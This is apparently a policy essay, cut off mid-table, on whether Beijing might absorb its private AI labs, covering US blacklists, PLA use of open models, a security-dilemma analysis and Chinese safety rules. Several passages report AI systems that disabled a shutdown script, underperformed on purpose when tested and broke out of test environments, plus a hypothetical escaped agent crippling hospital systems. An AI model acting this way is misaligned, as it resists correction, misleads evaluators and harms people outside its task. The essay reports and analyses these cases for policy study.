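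In 2025 an American interagency committee approved DeepSeek for the Entity List, a trade blacklist that restricts what American companies may sell to a firm. The committee acted because of DeepSeek's alleged support for China's military and intelligence services, according to Morales (2026), *DeepSeek was set to be added to US Entity List*. But as of June 2026 the Trump administration had not added DeepSeek or the more than 100 other companies the committee had approved. Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reports that the administration was trying to avoid friction with Beijing. *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (Global Times, 2026) reports that China's foreign ministry responded to the news by urging Washington to stop politicising trade and technology.

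Z.ai has been on the Entity List since January 2025. The US Commerce Department said Z.ai's research helped to modernise China's armed forces, and the company replied that the decision had no factual basis.

Alibaba is on a different list, the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. The Pentagon added 65 entities to it on 8 June 2026, including Alibaba and the search company Baidu, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Tencent has been on the list since 2025 and wants to be removed, Fortune (2026) reports. Companies on the list can't win new Pentagon contracts, and from 2027 the restrictions should also cover their products when other suppliers sell them. Being on the list does not bring direct sanctions.

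The Pentagon's stated grounds for blacklisting Alibaba give little information about what the company does for the PLA. Tang (2026), in *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department*, reports that the Pentagon cited Alibaba's alleged affiliations with the industry ministry and with SASAC, which supervises central state companies. Alibaba said in its lawsuit that it has no relationship with SASAC and holds no military certification or licence. It also argued that every company in China has to comply with the ministry's rules and that "a regulator is not an affiliate". A spokesperson told AFP that Alibaba is not part of any military-civil fusion strategy, according to CBS News' *Alibaba sues Pentagon over blacklist designation*.

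In November 2025, the Financial Times reported on a White House memo alleging that Alibaba had helped the PLA with operations against American targets. Alibaba called the allegation false.

Alibaba won part of its case on 26 October 2026, when a federal judge ordered the administration to stop enforcing a rule that bars the Pentagon from doing business with companies that lobby for Alibaba, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Wins Ruling on Lobbying Ban Tied to US Blacklisting* (2026). The ruling left Alibaba on the US blacklist. Another judge ruled against the drone maker DJI in a similar case in 2025, so Alibaba may well lose its challenge to the listing itself. Losing would not show that Alibaba works for the PLA, because a company can meet the list's broad criteria without selling anything to the armed forces.

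### Why the labs can still be mostly uninvolved

In June 2026, The Cairo Review found no evidence that Chinese AI labs had been deeply involved in China's military-industrial complex, and contrasted them with American labs whose models the Pentagon uses. That finding seems hard to reconcile with dozens of PLA tenders for DeepSeek tools.

The two findings are compatible because an army can use a lab's model without working with the lab, just as it can run Linux without help from the programmers who wrote it. Most of the public evidence is about PLA units that want a published model and the integrators that install it. McFaul and Bresnick also conclude that commercial labs build China's best models and that the PLA gets them through vendors or as open downloads.

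The PLA may also use a lab's public service, as a Moonshot customer with probable PLA ties apparently did. But the alleged leak of that customer's data to Anthropic gives the PLA a strong reason to run models on its own machines.

The Cairo Review's claim is weaker for the AI industry as a whole than for the start-ups. iFlytek builds large language models, the PLA has asked for them, and iFlytek's former subsidiary was the most successful private vendor in the CSET study. DeepSeek or Alibaba may also have classified contracts that outside researchers couldn't find, and Washington may have unpublished intelligence. On the public evidence, the frontier labs' models are fairly common in PLA tenders for language models, but the labs themselves are almost never the suppliers.

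### When military need would favour absorption

The PLA would have a much stronger reason to control a lab if it needed secret models. For example, it might want a model trained partly on classified data that finds software flaws as well as Mythos does. It couldn't rely on a published model, because the United States would have it too. The PLA would need some of the lab's best researchers for years, and would want to decide what they could publish and where they could work next.

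Even then, the state could set up a separate unit for researchers with clearance and leave the rest of the lab alone. This would work well if the military model differed from the commercial one only in the last stage of training. But if the dangerous abilities came from the main training run, the lab could give away much of the secret by publishing its ordinary model or describing how it was trained. AGI would probably pose this problem, since its military value would come from its general ability. Beijing could order the lab to stop publishing, but a private lab that could neither publish its best work nor sell it freely would lose much of the advantage of being private.

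Guaranteed access in wartime is a weaker reason for a takeover. The PLA can store copies of published models, and no foreign government can switch them off. It would still need updates and compute, but the state could requisition those in a war without already owning the lab. Owning the lab in peacetime would mainly let the PLA and the lab practise working together, which they could also do under a contract. Ownership also wouldn't protect access to the chips that Chinese labs rent abroad, which they would probably lose as soon as a war with the United States began.

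A lab might also refuse to help. The Cairo Review's first condition for a takeover is that a strategically indispensable lab resists state guidance, especially on military or security matters. The Pentagon had such a dispute with Anthropic in early 2026. An open refusal is less likely in China, where officials could threaten a founder's licences, listing and freedom to travel before they considered buying his company.

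How much a lab's refusal mattered would depend on whether the PLA had an alternative. As long as several labs have models of similar quality, the PLA can turn to Alibaba if DeepSeek says no. If one lab moved far ahead as AGI approached, its founder could effectively block the PLA from using the best technology, and Beijing would be very unlikely to tolerate that for long. It could pressure the company to replace him or take the company over. Neither would help much if the engineers disliked military work, because they could still do it badly, even for a state owner.

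## How an American AGI project could prompt consolidation

Beijing might also take over its labs, whatever DeepSeek or Alibaba had done, because it feared that Washington was turning American labs into a weapons programme. So far the American government has become more involved with its labs but doesn't run any of them, and Beijing has less drastic ways to respond than a merger.

### The security dilemma

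Political scientists speak of a "security dilemma" when one state's efforts to protect itself make another state feel less safe. The other state arms in response, and both end up worse off even if neither wanted a contest. Applied to AI labs, the argument runs like this:

1. Washington draws its labs closer, to guard their models against theft and to use them for defence.
2. Beijing can't see what happens in classified offices, so it assumes that the United States is building a weapon.
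3. To keep up, Beijing concentrates its own researchers and chips in a state project.
4. Washington takes this as proof that it was right to worry, and pulls its labs closer still.

The Cairo Review describes this kind of misreading as the biggest danger in the subject. Among the conditions that could push Beijing to harder measures, it gives special weight to American labs crossing a dangerous threshold while China still depends on private firms whose incentives don't match the state's.

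The Cairo Review's earlier essay, *A Costly Illusion of Control*, traces the fear to the idea that the first country to reach AGI would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead its rivals could not undo. A government that believed this would see waiting as dangerous. The essay warns that either side might consider attacking the other's data centres, and that Beijing might move against Taiwan, where the most advanced AI chips are made. Merging a few companies would be a mild response compared with either of these.

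Whether Beijing should answer an American project with its own depends on what it would gain. The invented numbers below rank the outcomes from Beijing's point of view, with 4 the best.

| | Washington leaves its labs private | Washington runs a state project |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing leaves its labs private | 4 | 1 |
| Beijing merges its labs | 3 | 2 |

Suppose Beijing puts the chance of an American project at *p*. Leaving its labs private is then worth 4 − 3*p* on average, and merging them is worth 3 − *p*. Merging is worth more when *p* is above 0.5, so Beijing would merge its labs if it thought an American project more likely than not. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Beijing would merge its labs only because it feared an American project, so reassurance could prevent the merger. If merging while American labs stayed private were worth 5 to Beijing instead of 3, the game would become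 a prisoner's dilemma, and Beijing would merge its labs whatever Washington did.

The weak point of the argument is the 2 in the table, which is based on the assumption that one merged Chinese lab would do better against an American project than several private labs would. If a merger made China lose so many good researchers and rented chips that the 2 fell below 1, Beijing should leave the labs alone even if it were certain about the American project. The security dilemma gives Beijing a reason to try harder, but a separate argument is needed to show that trying harder means merging the labs.

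### What Washington has done

According to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), a real American project would bring AGI development together under the government's direct control. The government might not need to buy any companies. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, it could perhaps compel firms to accept defence contracts and direct the supply of chips until nobody outside the project could train a frontier model. Whether the law allows this is in dispute.

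Nothing Washington has done comes near that. The table places the main events on the same five-step scale as Beijing's moves.

| American event | Date | Step reached |
|---|---|---|
| Congressional commission calls for an AGI programme | November 2024 | None: advice to Congress |
| Genesis Mission | November 2025 | None: research grants and partnerships |
| Pentagon labels Anthropic a supply-chain risk | February 2026 | 2: pressure through contracts |
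| National Security Agency uses Mythos | Reported June 2026 | None: the agency is a customer |
| Executive order on early government access | June 2026 | 2 at most: labs may refuse |
| Limits on foreign access to Mythos and Fable | June 2026 | 4, for access to two models |

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI as the first recommendation in its *2024 Executive Summary* (2024). It proposed multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a "DX" rating that would put their orders ahead of almost everyone else's. The companies would have become contractors but kept their owners. Congress has not created the programme.

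The commission seems to have dropped the idea of an AGI programme. It published 30 new recommendations on 18 November 2026, and Radio Free Asia's summary, *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), covers security reviews for Chinese open-weight models, chip exports and a national data initiative, but does not mention such a programme.

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission on 24 November 2025. In his order, printed in the Federal Register (2025), he called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The mission has mostly funded science. According to the Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026), it had 297 research projects at 369 institutions after a year, on subjects such as designing nuclear plants and planning the electricity grid. Partners had contributed tools and computing worth $2.5 billion. The mission aims to double American scientific productivity within a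 decade.

In October the US Department of Energy announced $159 million for the second phase of the Genesis Mission and $96 million for early-career researchers (Graham, 2026, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*). The total, $255 million, is about a sixtieth of what DeepSeek raised that month.

The mission's language is much more alarming than its budget. The department now uses "Super Intelligence (SI)" where Trump's order used "AI", so Genesis's supercomputer is officially an "SI supercomputer". A Chinese official who read only the announcements could easily mistake a set of research grants for a race to build superintelligence.

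The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began when the company refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 Trump and his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused Anthropic of endangering national security and labelled it a supply-chain risk. A federal judge in California struck down the blacklisting in August (Weinger 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*). But on 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different rule. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The government responded to a lab that refused its terms by no longer buying from it, which is almost the reverse of absorbing it.

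Meanwhile, according to reports in early June, the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying, was using Anthropic's best model, Mythos, to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. Anthropic had placed engineers inside the agency. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, so one part of the Pentagon was relying on a company that another part was trying to remove. That looks more like improvisation than a national project, but it would hardly reassure the people who run the Chinese networks.

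The June executive order rejected licences for frontier models and created a voluntary arrangement under which labs can give the government 30 days' access to a model before release. The Cairo Review reports that several AI executives believe officials now expect early access whether or not the law requires it.

The limits on foreign access went furthest. In June the administration barred all foreign nationals from accessing Mythos or Fable, its version for the general public. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic switched off both models for everybody because it couldn't check nationalities in real time. Washington lifted the controls on Fable after Anthropic added safeguards, but in July only some trusted American organisations could use Mythos. For a few weeks the state decided who could use a private lab's finished product, though it had no say over what Anthropic trained next.

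Washington could go further. In June, Trump expressed interest in the government owning shares in the leading labs. His administration had already taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization" in connection with superintelligence. A small government stake in OpenAI would give Washington roughly the same position in that company as Beijing has in DeepSeek.

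### How it looks from China

According to The Cairo Review, Chinese analysts see the Anthropic dispute and the engineers at the NSA as proof that Washington will not let a company's values override national security once AI becomes strategically important. The essay doesn't name these analysts, so it is hard to know how many officials agree with them. Because the party already has the last word in China, a reader in Beijing could find the lesson a good argument for the present system.

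Mythos worried officials more directly. Two people familiar with the government's talks with AI companies told Reuters in July that the authorities were deeply worried about the model's ability to exploit software flaws, and about Washington using it against Chinese interests. State media had expressed similar concerns. Zhou Hongyi, who founded the cybersecurity company 360, said China needed to develop its own Mythos. His company is a major supplier to the government and would probably profit from such an effort, but even he did not go as far as calling for the labs to be merged.

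So far, Beijing has come closest to imitating Washington on access to models. Around the time Washington limited foreign use of Mythos and Fable, China's commerce ministry began talking with the labs about limiting foreign use of Chinese models.

Beijing has some reason to discount the commission that proposed the AGI programme. *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (Guancha, 2026), a report by a nationalist Chinese news site, calls it a hawkish body that hypes the Chinese threat. In July, on the commission's first visit to China in seven years, its delegation failed to get many of the meetings it wanted. Denis Simon, who has long studied Chinese technology, explained that Beijing sees the commission as a participant in policy, not a neutral investigator. A cautious planner might still treat its proposals as a preview of what Washington will do in five years.

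In public, Chinese leaders' concern has been about a specific spy agency having a specific hacking tool. None of this is evidence that they believe an American AGI weapons programme already exists, though they have plenty of material on which to base that belief, and what they say in private could be quite different.

### Washington's half of the loop

American politicians already tend to treat China's labs as arms of the state. The USCC's 2024 summary described some Chinese model developers as "ostensibly private". On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint House committee report on Chinese models. Its foreword compares the models to Huawei and ZTE telecoms equipment, describing both as technology that is developed under the party's authority and spreads before Washington understands the danger. The report calls open-weight publishing a deliberate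 Chinese strategy, backed by state policy and capital, and includes an annex on Zhipu and the PLA's cyber force.

The technology executive Alvin Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, gives a more commercial explanation. He says Alibaba published its models to win cloud customers, DeepSeek to attract researchers and MiniMax to build a following among developers. Beijing can still support a practice that companies began for their own reasons. But if Congress already sees private labs as state labs, keeping them private gains Beijing little trust in Washington, and absorbing them would reduce that trust less than one might think.

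Yet the House committees recommend an American open-weight alternative, better tracking of Chinese models and penalties for copying American ones. The data proposals in the USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) fit the same pattern. The report has a chapter on how China turns data into "assets and ammunition", and the commission's vice-chair, Mike Kuiken, said in August that its most important recommendation was a national data strategy for the United States. Guancha mocked this in a headline as America shouting that it must have one too. So the two governments copy and provoke each other, but so far they have responded to controls with more controls, not with a state lab.

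### Other answers Beijing could give

The most obvious use for the money would be chips, since merging the labs wouldn't produce more of them. When Washington restricted chip exports in 2022, Beijing put its effort into Huawei and its suppliers.

Beijing has even been willing to give up foreign chips for this. After Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, the Chinese government required companies to get approval before buying it. Graylin writes that remarks by the American commerce secretary suggested Nvidia had sold none by the spring of 2026. If Beijing had thought it was in a sprint against an American weapons programme, it probably would not have turned away good processors. But this happened before the reports about the NSA, and Beijing's view may have hardened since.

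Stealing technology is cheaper than developing it. Witnesses told a House hearing in June that decades of technology theft had strengthened Beijing (Magnier, 2026, *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*). Hastings-Woodhouse cites a finding by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, that without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing their models.

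An American project could hurt China without frightening it. Chinese labs couldn't distil a model that stayed inside a classified data centre, and a state project would also be harder to steal from. Beijing would then have to fund more of its own frontier research. That need is a stronger reason to concentrate resources than a misunderstanding about American motives, because better communication would not remove it. Even so, Beijing could give the extra chips to one or two private labs.

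Beijing could also wait for its companies to catch up. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking ability. Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. If that gap holds, a private Chinese lab could match Mythos before officials had finished merging the labs. A merger would look faster only if the gap became much longer or stopped closing.

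China could also respond by competing for something else. Graylin uses the stag hunt too, but in his version the stag is superintelligence and the hares are everyday uses of AI. He describes the United States pursuing superintelligence alone while China pursues everyday uses through cheap models, factory robots and apps such as Doubao, which has more than 100 million daily users. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* also finds that industry constraints and Beijing's priorities have led Chinese developers to compete along other lines. *A Costly Illusion of Control* draws on a study Graylin co-wrote, so the two are not independent sources.

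Graylin's comparison to a stag hunt is flawed because no hunter can catch the stag alone, whereas it is far from obvious that the United States needs China's help to build superintelligence. If American companies can build it by themselves, China would be in serious trouble if it had pursued only the smaller prizes, the hares. Graylin replies that rivals would soon copy any breakthrough, as the Soviet Union did with the atomic bomb after four years. That is a reasonable bet as long as Chinese labs stay within months of American ones.

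The American example gives Beijing a reason to keep its labs private. The United States leads in AI with several competing companies, and a government that wanted to imitate it would fund competing labs, buy their models and demand to see them early. Even the Manhattan Project relied on private contractors such as DuPont, which built and ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford. But if Washington used the Defense Production Act to reserve the country's chips for a single project, Beijing would have much more reason to be afraid, as well as an American precedent for consolidation.

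### Talks as a brake

In the stag hunt, anything that makes an American state project seem less likely also makes a Chinese one less likely. The two governments discussed a dialogue on frontier AI at their summit in Beijing in May 2026, mainly because of Mythos. In June, The Cairo Review expected such talks to be more useful for managing crises than for limiting the technology. It suggested that the best realistic result would be narrow understandings about incidents and catastrophic risks.

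Xi visited the White House on 24 September, and Washington then announced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios. Trump arrived in Shenzhen on 18 November for further talks. He said afterwards that he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). China said in its account of the talks that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements.

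Verbal agreements are easy to abandon, and Congress was moving the other way. The House committees published their report two days after Trump landed in Shenzhen. The talks also give neither side a way to check what the other's labs are doing. An American promise that Genesis is only a science programme would be more credible if Chinese experts could see its computing budget, but neither government seems likely to offer such access.

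The incident channel could still keep Beijing from mistaking an accident for an American attack. If the company that OpenAI's models hacked in July had been a Chinese bank or power company, officials there might well have made that mistake, and a quick explanation from Washington could have helped a great deal. But the channel can do little about the NSA's reported work with Mythos, because that work was deliberate.

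## Safety and social stability as motives for tighter control

Beijing might also tighten its control of the labs because of dangers at home, whatever Washington does. Chinese officials and their advisers have four main fears: that an AI system will escape human control, that someone will use one for a cyber or biological attack, that AI will cause mass unemployment, and that a private company will gain political influence through its models. Only the last gives officials much reason to care who owns a lab. For the other three, the state could get most of what it needs from licensing, which would require labs to get a permit before training or using a model above a certain level of ability.

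### AI that escapes control

The CAC has been planning since 2024 for the possibility that humans lose control of AI. Under its guidance, a national standards committee has published three versions of an AI safety framework. In the first, the committee wrote that future AI might obtain resources on its own, copy itself and compete with people for control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). In 2025 the committee added the possibility of a sudden "leap" in intelligence. According to a later expert commentary on the CAC's website, the aim was to guard against threats to human survival.

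The third version, National Technical Committee 260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), came out on 14 September and treats some of these dangers as already present. The committee cites industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, deliberately did worse when they noticed they were being tested, or broke out of a test environment and into real systems. It also says that AI has begun to improve itself at an accelerating pace, and that people need to watch whether they can still predict and control the results. Two bodies under the CAC helped draft the text, along with research institutes and companies, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

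Other agencies have added guidelines and tests. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports on a state-led benchmark for problems such as data leaks and invented answers. The table shows what labs are expected to do under the main measures.

| Measure | Date | Force | What a lab has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework 3.0 | September 2026 | Guidance | Match safeguards to a system's use, intelligence and scale; follow advice on research, deployment and operation |
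| Guidelines on AI agents | May 2026 | Guidance | Be able to detect, interrupt, block and recover from an agent's improper actions; leave final decisions to users |
| Safety standards | Various | Mostly voluntary | May hire outside assessors; outside bodies may audit open models |
| State-led safety benchmark | Under construction in July 2026 | None yet | Nothing yet |
| National emergency plan | Revised in 2025 | Binds officials | Nothing directly; the plan covers AI security incidents |
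| Rules on reporting cyber incidents | November 2025 | Binding | Report a serious incident to the provincial CAC office within four hours |
| Rules on public generative AI | 2023 | Binding | File the service and pass tests, mostly on content |

Neither of the binding rules on labs requires them to test unreleased models for dangerous abilities. The State Council announced in 2023 that it would work towards a broader AI law, according to DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023), but then put it off while China tried to catch up with ChatGPT. In August 2026, a foreign ministry official told a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up its research into AI legislation. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg, reported in November that officials were preparing standards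 for the whole life of an AI system and a law covering data, compute and algorithms. The officials gave no timetable. In early December, China still appeared to have no binding rules specifically for frontier models.

Voluntary disclosure hasn't filled the gap. SemiAnalysis found published safety results for only 31 of the 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers had released since 2021, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only nine models had results by launch day. The companies may have run tests without publishing the results, and some are becoming more open about the danger. Liang Wenfeng co-wrote a recent DeepSeek paper warning that agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy", according to Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026). In early December, DeepSeek published its own policy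 on systemic risks, with stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models.

Licensing could close most of this gap, because the CAC could make reports and inspections a condition of training and stop a run that looked dangerous. A state owner would need the same inspectors to know when to intervene. The one real advantage of ownership is that a merger would end the race inside China, where rival labs may cut corners for fear of falling behind. A common safety standard would only slow that race, and officials would have to catch the labs that cheated. The race with American labs would continue in either case.

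China could also slow its labs down without buying them. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development in an essay that also asked for tighter chip controls on China. The Chinese foreign ministry called it "fearmongering". But *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Zhuang and Sheehan, 2026) finds that the official attacks were mostly about how Amodei had described China. Some influential Chinese policy advisers told Zhuang and Sheehan that they were interested in a slowdown as one response to growing risks. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, has instead suggested that Chinese developers may need to speed up until they "also feel the risks".

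If Beijing agreed to a slowdown, it would have to limit how much compute each lab used for training. That would put compute under state command, the fourth step of control, but the labs could keep their owners.

### Cyber and biological attacks

The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote in September that American models such as Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure. He called for a "comprehensive security barrier" (Hengesbaugh's translation, in *Why runaway AI development does not serve China's interests*). His warning is a better argument for helping Chinese labs build defensive tools than for absorbing them, since absorbing DeepSeek would not stop American models from being used against Chinese power stations. Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, used GLM-5.2, from the Chinese lab Z.ai, to analyse a break-in by escaped OpenAI agents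 in July, because more restricted American models had proved less useful.

Chinese models are becoming dangerous too. MiniMax reported that its new M4 had found many serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used software and had successfully attacked the company's own infrastructure. Ma (2026) writes in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* that MiniMax kept some abilities out of the public version and would offer them only to a limited set of Chinese research institutions. No one has reported an official order behind this decision.

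The government's own measures are mostly general. In the 2026 framework, the standards committee warns that attackers can now direct complex attacks using ordinary language and that defences built on fixed rules may fail. Earlier versions also mentioned knowledge of biological weapons, but it is hard to find a Chinese rule that requires labs to test their models for such knowledge.

To prevent misuse, the state needs to decide whether a lab may release a model and who may use its riskiest functions, and it can do both through licensing. State ownership might protect better against theft, though a licence could also require better protection. Once a lab has published a model's weights, neither a regulator nor an owner can recall the copies.

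### Jobs

In early 2024, Sheehan informally surveyed about a dozen Chinese policy specialists, who ranked the effect on jobs sixth out of seven AI risks (*China is getting worried about AI & jobs*). When he repeated the survey in early 2026, jobs came second, almost level with misinformation. Sheehan calls the surveys very unscientific, but official documents also show growing concern about jobs.

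Several advisers told Sheehan that a dispute in Wuhan had changed officials' minds. In 2024, as Baidu expanded its robotaxi service there, a local taxi company published a letter accusing technology firms of "snatching the rice bowls" of drivers. The complaint became a leading topic on Chinese social media. The party watches online anger closely and worries even more about workers who organise.

The response so far has been mainly studies and promises. The AI Plus plan called for assessments of how new AI applications affect employment. A national standard later explained how to do them, but the assessments were not mandatory. In January 2026 the labour ministry promised a policy on AI and jobs. The only measure with immediate force was a Beijing arbitrator's ruling that a company had broken labour law by dismissing someone because AI could do the job. In November officials said they would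 monitor job losses and protect the workers affected.

Owning the labs would do little to prevent job losses, because jobs disappear at the companies that use AI. State ownership of Baidu would not have brought Wuhan's taxi drivers more passengers, and it would have given them a reason to blame the government. A state owner could spend a lab's profits on the unemployed, but Chinese labs have earned little so far, and Xi has warned that "welfarism" breeds idleness. Officials who want to slow the losses have better tools in labour law and in permits for services such as robotaxis.

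They may also hesitate to use those tools, since the AI Plus plan commits them to spreading AI quickly. Singer thinks in *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire* that China might be the first country that has to deal with AI's effects on its labour market.

### Companies with too much influence

Chinese leaders seldom discuss threats to the party's power in public, so there is less official evidence for the fourth fear. The Swiss news article *Jetzt hat sogar China Angst vor KI* (Pejakovic, 2026) contrasts American executives who warn of human extinction with party officials who worry about staying in power. Beijing's treatment of the internet companies is better evidence of this fear.

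In November 2020 regulators stopped the stock listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, at the last minute. Ant's founder, Jack Ma, had criticised them in a speech days earlier. Regulators fined Alibaba $2.8 billion the next year for monopolistic practices. In January 2023 Ant announced changes that cut Ma's share of the votes from more than half to about 6%. The state ended his control of Ant but did not take over either company.

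Singer and Sheehan suggest that chatbots worry the party less than social media does, because a chatbot gives a forbidden answer to one person while a post can reach millions. That is less reassuring if a hundred million people ask the same model for advice every day, because a slight bias in its answers could influence public opinion without producing a viral post that censors could delete.

An AGI lab could be harder to deal with than Ant. If one lab far outpaced the others and ministries depended on its model, officials could hardly withdraw its licence. They could take away the founder's votes, but his engineers might remain loyal to him. Majority state ownership would address this fear better than any of the others, because the state could appoint the managers and decide who got the model. But it would also give the founder's influence to whichever official ran the lab, and party leaders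 have good reason to fear rivals inside the party too.

### The cycle of growth and control

Singer and Sheehan argue that Chinese AI policy swings between growth and control. When leaders think China is technologically weak, they loosen the rules and use technology to help the economy. When they feel strong, they tighten control. The state of the economy matters too, because a crackdown is easier to afford when growth is healthy. Their four periods fit into a simple table:

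| | Healthy growth | Weak growth |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders think China is behind | 2017 to early 2020: heavy investment, few rules | Late 2022 to early 2025: softer rules |
| Leaders think China is strong | 2020 to late 2022: crackdown | Since early 2025: unclear |

The first three periods fit two explanations. Confidence alone may be enough to produce a crackdown, or a crackdown may also need a healthy economy. Their predictions differ only when technology is strong and growth is weak, a combination that China is now experiencing for the first time since AI became a national priority.

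Late 2026 still looks like that combination. Chinese models are strong, but Sheehan describes weak wages and consumption alongside booming high-tech exports, and young people have trouble finding work. The government's actions have also been mixed. It has mainly controlled people, data and foreign ties. Already in 2025, officials in Zhejiang were reportedly screening DeepSeek's potential investors and telling headhunters to leave its staff alone, and some employees had surrendered their passports. But the labs still have few binding rules about what they build. In the 2026 framework, the standards committee calls promoting AI innovation the "first priority" (第一要务) and, in the same passage, asks for research into catastrophic risks.

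This pattern makes sense if leaders want more control but need to protect growth. A travel limit costs the economy little in the short run, while closing a leading lab could frighten investors across the industry. If so, over the next year or two Beijing will most likely add targeted controls and move slowly towards binding safety rules, with heavier regulation if the economy recovers. If leaders conclude from Mythos and its successors that China has fallen behind again, they would probably loosen the rules, as they did after ChatGPT.

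The theory is a weak guide to whether Beijing would absorb the labs, because it rests on only a few periods and concerns how strictly Beijing regulates companies rather than whether it takes them over. Even at the height of the tech crackdown, Beijing left Alibaba, Ant and Didi in private hands. It did destroy much of the private tutoring industry, which was worth tens of billions of dollars, so economic cost alone would not always stop it.

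### A hypothetical cyberattack

Suppose an unreleased agent escapes from a private Chinese lab's test environment and disables the appointment and billing systems of several dozen Chinese hospitals for four days. The escape itself is plausible, since Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute in August.

The hospitals would have to report the attack within hours, though investigators might need much longer to trace it to the lab. The CAC would then summon the lab's executives and send officials to its offices, as it did with DeepSeek and Moonshot in September. Police would probably stop key staff from leaving the country.

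Within days, the CAC could take the lab's chatbot offline and tell app stores to remove it, as it did with Didi's app in 2021. But this would not stop an agent running inside the lab, so officials would also have to cut off the lab's compute. They would then have reached the fourth step of control almost immediately, without buying any shares in the lab.

The lab would then enter what officials call "rectification". It would have to explain the escape, rebuild its test systems and satisfy the regulators before it could resume normal work. Ant's rectification took more than two and a half years, longer than Didi's. A frontier lab would fall far behind in that time, so officials would have good reason to let research restart under supervision.

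The hospitals could sue for damages, but they would have to show that the lab was at fault. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, reports that the Supreme People's Court applies this fault requirement to generative AI software. According to the official commentary, developers owe more care as their systems become more autonomous.

Supervision might mean stationing inspectors in a lab. China has not proposed the permanent monitors at AI companies that Anthropic advocates. However, officials from seven agencies moved into Didi's offices in July 2021 to review the company, and officials could do the same at an AI lab and stay. If the lab needed their approval for every large training run, the state would be directing much of its research.

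If the inspectors found that managers had ignored warnings or hidden the escape, the government would probably force them out and might prosecute them. If the inspectors found an honest mistake, the lab might get a fine and a new head of safety.

Absorption would become likely only if these measures failed or left the lab unable to survive. The suspension might have bankrupted it, leaving a state company to buy what remained. Officials might be unable to find a new chief executive whom both they and the engineers trusted. Or they might decide the model was too dangerous for any private company to keep. By then the state would already control the lab's compute, releases and management, so buying it would mainly determine who kept the profits and who paid the hospitals.

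If the hospitals were American, Beijing would have to convince Washington that the Chinese state had not ordered the attack, which would be much harder if the state owned the lab. The new incident channel could help, but only if officials answered it. Thorbecke recalls that Beijing declined a Pentagon call on a crisis line during the 2023 dispute over a Chinese balloon.

### When the regulator becomes the developer

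A state project could also make an accident more likely. China's railway ministry once built the railways, ran the trains and supervised their safety. In July 2011 two high-speed trains collided near Wenzhou, killing 40 people. Investigators found serious design flaws in the signalling equipment and blamed the ministry for approving it without proper checks. In 2013 the government abolished the ministry and gave its commercial and regulatory work to separate bodies.

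A national AGI project could recreate the old ministry's conflict of interest. If a vice-premier had promised the Politburo results by a certain date, a CAC inspector would find it very hard to stop a training run, whereas the CAC can suspend a private lab without overruling a vice-premier.

Secrecy would add to the danger. British testers could examine Kimi K3, and outside researchers can look for faults in any published model. A classified project would have no foreign testers and few customers to report problems. Private labs already publish very little about safety, and a secret state lab would probably publish nothing.

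Supporters of a state project could argue that it would end the race between Chinese labs and make dangerous models harder to steal. That argument is strong if haste and theft are the main dangers, but weaker if developers misunderstand their own model, because independent testers would be more likely to notice the problem. Beijing could keep a separate regulator alongside the project, as it has for the railways since 2013. The regulator would need the power to overrule the project's leaders, which only the top leadership could grant, and the top leadership would also be waiting for results.

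## How a takeover could be carried out, and which crises could bring it

If party leaders decided to absorb a lab, no Chinese court would stop them. The law would still affect how fast they could act, whom they had to pay and whether foreign investors could sue. Under the Legislation Law, the national legislature, not a ministry, must set the rules for expropriating private property.

Beijing could choose among five main routes. The times in the table are rough estimates.

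| Route | Likely time | Who gets paid | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale of shares to state funds | Weeks for a private lab, months for a listed one | Sellers, at a negotiated price | The founder usually has to agree |
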